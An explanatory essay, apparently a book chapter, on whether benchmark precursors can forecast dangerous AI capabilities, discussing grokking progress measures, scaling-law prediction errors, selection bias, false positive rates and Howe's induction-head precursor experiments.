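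The difficulty in forecasting is knowing which metric to watch. After seeing a jump, a researcher can search for a score that rose smoothly beforehand, and will probably find one if there are enough scores to choose from.

### Choosing the measure once the capability is known

The clearest example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs used in training but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it rather suddenly learned to solve nearly all of the others too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

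Nanda and colleagues then took the finished network apart. It had learned to turn each number into a set of angles and to add the angles, using waves of five particular frequencies out of 56 possible ones. With this knowledge they defined two measures of progress and traced them back through training:

- Restricted loss shows how well the network does if it can use only the five frequencies.
- Excluded loss shows how badly it does on the training pairs without them.

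Both measures began to change at about epoch 1,400, as the network gradually built its method of addition. The loss on unseen pairs dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. In retrospect, the measures showed progress up to 8,000 epochs before the jump.

Someone watching the network at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five of the 56 frequencies to follow, and there are about 3.8 million possible combinations. A third measure, the Gini coefficient, avoids this problem because it tracks only how strongly the network concentrates on a few frequencies, whichever they are. In this experiment, though, it rose sharply only after epoch 9,400, when performance on unseen pairs was already improving, so it gave much less notice than the measures that depend on knowing the frequencies.

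The first two measures also have no obvious false positive rate. Nanda and colleagues found that the network never made the jump without weight decay, which pushes its weights towards zero, or a similar constraint. Networks trained without one would be natural controls, but they have no finished mechanism from which to read off the five frequencies, so the measures cannot be computed for them in the same way.

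The study was meant to explain the jump, and none of this counts against it as an explanation. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen. Hindsight of this kind is still normal in the field. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages of training.

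### Reporting only tasks that proved predictable

Developers train small models to predict how larger ones will perform. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used this approach to predict the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on each of three sets of training data, from experiments that needed a twentieth of the computing power. The table gives the difference between the predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

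| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

The predictions are often poor for single tasks but extremely good for the average, where overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. A developer worried about one dangerous capability cannot rely on this cancellation. The best result is also fragile. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest model out of the data used to fit the prediction, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

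Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a collection of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped.

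Gadre and colleagues openly state their selection rule, which keeps tasks that small models can already partly do. They report that adding tasks close to chance does not invalidate their results, and they list predicting individual tasks as future work. But the rule removes the tasks on which small models still fail, where a safety team most needs advance warning. A reader who took the accuracy of predictions for the 17-task average as typical of AI forecasting would be misled.

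The 39% can also change from one set of experiments to another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second group of researchers and highlighted three whose trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set of experiments and followed a clean curve in the other. The two groups used different model designs and numbers of answer choices. A task that a developer picks for monitoring because it once scaled smoothly may not do so again.

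### How many benchmarks get a perfect record by luck

A researcher who chooses benchmarks after the fact from many candidates can find some that rose before every dangerous capability purely by luck. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 50 benchmarks, none with any real connection to the three dangerous capabilities that have already appeared. Each benchmark has an even chance of rising before any given capability, and all these outcomes are independent. The chance that a particular benchmark rose before all three is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. On average, about six of the 50 will have a perfect record, and there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will.

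If the researcher publishes those six as precursors, each still has only an even chance of rising before the fourth capability. Clements and Ozgul had a similar problem when they scored 127 combinations of indicators on the same laboratory populations.

More past capabilities would weed out the lucky benchmarks, but only if benchmarks do not rise most of the time anyway.

| Chance of rising before any given capability | Perfect records expected after 3 capabilities | Perfect records expected after 10 capabilities |
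|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 17 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 36 | 17 |

In the last row, 17 of the 50 benchmarks would have a perfect record even after ten capabilities, and they would probably rise before the eleventh too. But if they rise just as often in periods when no new capability follows, a rise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a new capability is coming.

Real AI benchmarks are probably closer to the last row than the first. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) analysed the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on common tests. A single factor, which amounts to general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%.

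If general ability drives most scores, abilities will tend to appear in order of difficulty. Scores on any fairly easy test will then rise before any difficult capability appears, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. For example, scores on a school-level mathematics test might rise before models can either find software vulnerabilities or design a pathogen, but nobody could use that rise to predict which of the two abilities would come next.

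A factor that drives most scores can also help to predict them. The smaller factors leave some room for specific precursors too. Programming tests were especially informative about how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The 80% figure also depends on which models and tests the researchers included, as they acknowledge. To establish that a precursor is specific, though, a developer still has to show that it predicts the capability better than general ability does.

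### Reasons to trust a precursor without a record

Some precursors are not based on past cases. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that developers monitor "precursory capabilities", smaller skills a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing. Google similarly analyses the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need.

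Choosing a precursor skill because it is necessary is a strong answer to the objection about hindsight. Developers can identify such a skill before any model has the dangerous capability, when there are no past cases to pick it from. If the skill is necessary, every model with the capability has it, so the detection rate is 100% by definition.

However, the argument does not establish the false positive rate. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability before it passes a test for a skill that the capability requires. Passing raises that probability to 34% if 10% of models without the capability also pass, but only to 8% if 60% of them do. For example, the ability to write code may be necessary for writing malicious software, but many harmless models can write code.

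Necessary skills are much more useful for ruling a capability out. A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot have the capability, however many other models have the skill. Developers rely heavily on this inference. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the defined levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release.

Failing a test does not always rule out a capability, because the model might have passed with better tools. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Google tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools that people are likely to build around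 them. The list of necessary skills may also be wrong if a model can cause the same harm in a way that nobody considered.

AI progress also differs from the chance excursions that Boettiger and Hastings simulated. Developers improve models deliberately, with more computing power, more data and better methods, so there is little reason to expect the same bias. AI progress is more like a lake that farmers load with more phosphorus every year, or a gradually warming climate. But even in such systems an indicator can rise for years whether or not a transition is near, so researchers still have to count the false alarms.

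### Forecasts fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing a prediction before the result exists. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* did this in May 2024. It published formulas for predicting how future models would perform, then tested them on 20 models collected by the start of September, including the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The paper reports that the predictions were accurate, even for tasks on which scores had seemed to jump.

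The formulas were fixed in advance, but the choice of tasks still involved hindsight. The main test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had already classified as emergent, so researchers already knew that models could learn them. The result is good evidence that general ability predicts how well a new model will do on such tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that no model has learned, where the forecaster does not know whether a jump in performance is coming.

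Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the best scores that any model would achieve. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method was typically off by about 8 percentage points. They chose the second-best method, which was off by 9.5 points, because it needed only release dates and ratings from a public website where people vote on chatbot answers. In February 2025 they published their forecasts for January 2026.

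| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast with simple tools | Forecast with the best public tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity tasks | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.73 | No forecast |

(The RE-Bench score is not a percentage. Pimpale and colleagues took the highest achievable score to be 1.67.) Unlike a retrospective study, a forecast of this kind can publicly turn out to be wrong. But the gap between 54% and 87% for the same benchmark is much larger than the typical error in the earlier tests, so a developer's choice of tools could matter more than the accuracy of the trend. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their figures might be too low, because they had not allowed for models that use more computing power on each answer.

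Newer methods are more accurate on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the score histories of published models to predict how such histories continue. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it worked on families of models absent from its training data.

All three projects predict benchmark scores. A developer who trusts these predictions still has to decide what score on a cybersecurity test would mean that a model can carry out a serious attack. Average errors over many tasks also do not show how often a dangerous capability would follow a high score.

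### A precursor tested on networks that could not learn the capability

Howe's experiments come closest to measuring both rates, although only for one simple ability in very small networks. The ability is induction, which here means continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. If a sequence contains "A B" and later "A" again, a network with this ability will predict "B". Induction builds on a simpler mechanism in which the network, at each position, attends to the previous word or symbol. Howe used the strength of that mechanism as the precursor.

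The study began with 30 networks that differed only in their random starting point. They acquired induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared earlier by a median of 975 steps, and the networks developed it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). A warning based on overall training loss ranked the networks equally well but came only 50 steps before induction. Reporting only the correlation would have made the two warnings look equally useful.

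Howe then settled on a rule that induction should follow within 825 to 1,125 steps once the precursor passed a set level. Howe applied this rule to new kinds of network and to blocked networks, which could not acquire induction because their training data contained no repetition or they had too few layers. The last row of the table uses a revised rule, explained below.

| What was new in the test | Networks that acquired induction when predicted | False alarms in blocked networks |
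|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new learning rate, with the revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe revised the rule after finding that it depended on how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, made the delay between precursor and capability 2.27 times as long. Across 80 networks, the delay was closer to a constant fraction of the total time than to a constant number of steps. The revised rule therefore predicts induction at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the precursor appeared, or between steps 5,550 and 6,800 for a precursor at step 5,000. Howe found this pattern after the fact but set the new rule before the third test, so the five successes are a fair but small check on it.

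The most important result for precursor benchmarks is that the false positive rate rose from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 when the artificial language changed, although the mechanism and its role in induction stayed the same. In the first language, attending to the previous symbol was useful only for induction. This precursor never appeared in the ten networks trained without repetition, so its appearance was very strong evidence that induction would follow. Howe then tried to break this rule by designing a language in which attending to the previous symbol was useful even without induction. The precursor appeared in all ten networks trained on that language without repetition.

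This result weakens the argument from necessity. Induction depended on the precursor in both languages, but in the second an alarm was useless because it went off whether or not the network could ever acquire induction. A large model may likewise learn a skill that developers monitor only because the skill is useful for thousands of ordinary tasks.

To reduce false alarms, Howe also required a slight improvement, at the same time, in the network's ability to copy repeated sequences. The combined signal gave no false alarms in either language and still appeared well before induction, by a median of 1,900 steps in the second language. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked networks for suitable versions of the signal, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

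Howe also describes a probe of a network's internal state that looked like the best precursor in earlier experiments on grokking, where it appeared to give 34,200 steps of notice. In a confirmation test with new networks, it raised false alarms where the capability never arrived. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training rather than the approach of the capability.

These experiments would be hard to repeat on the largest models. Most of the capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor inside the network, and a company that trains one very expensive model has no blocked copy to compare it with. Howe suggests making such controls by removing the training data that a capability depends on. Training a smaller model this way could at least show whether a proposed precursor rises even when the capability cannot develop.
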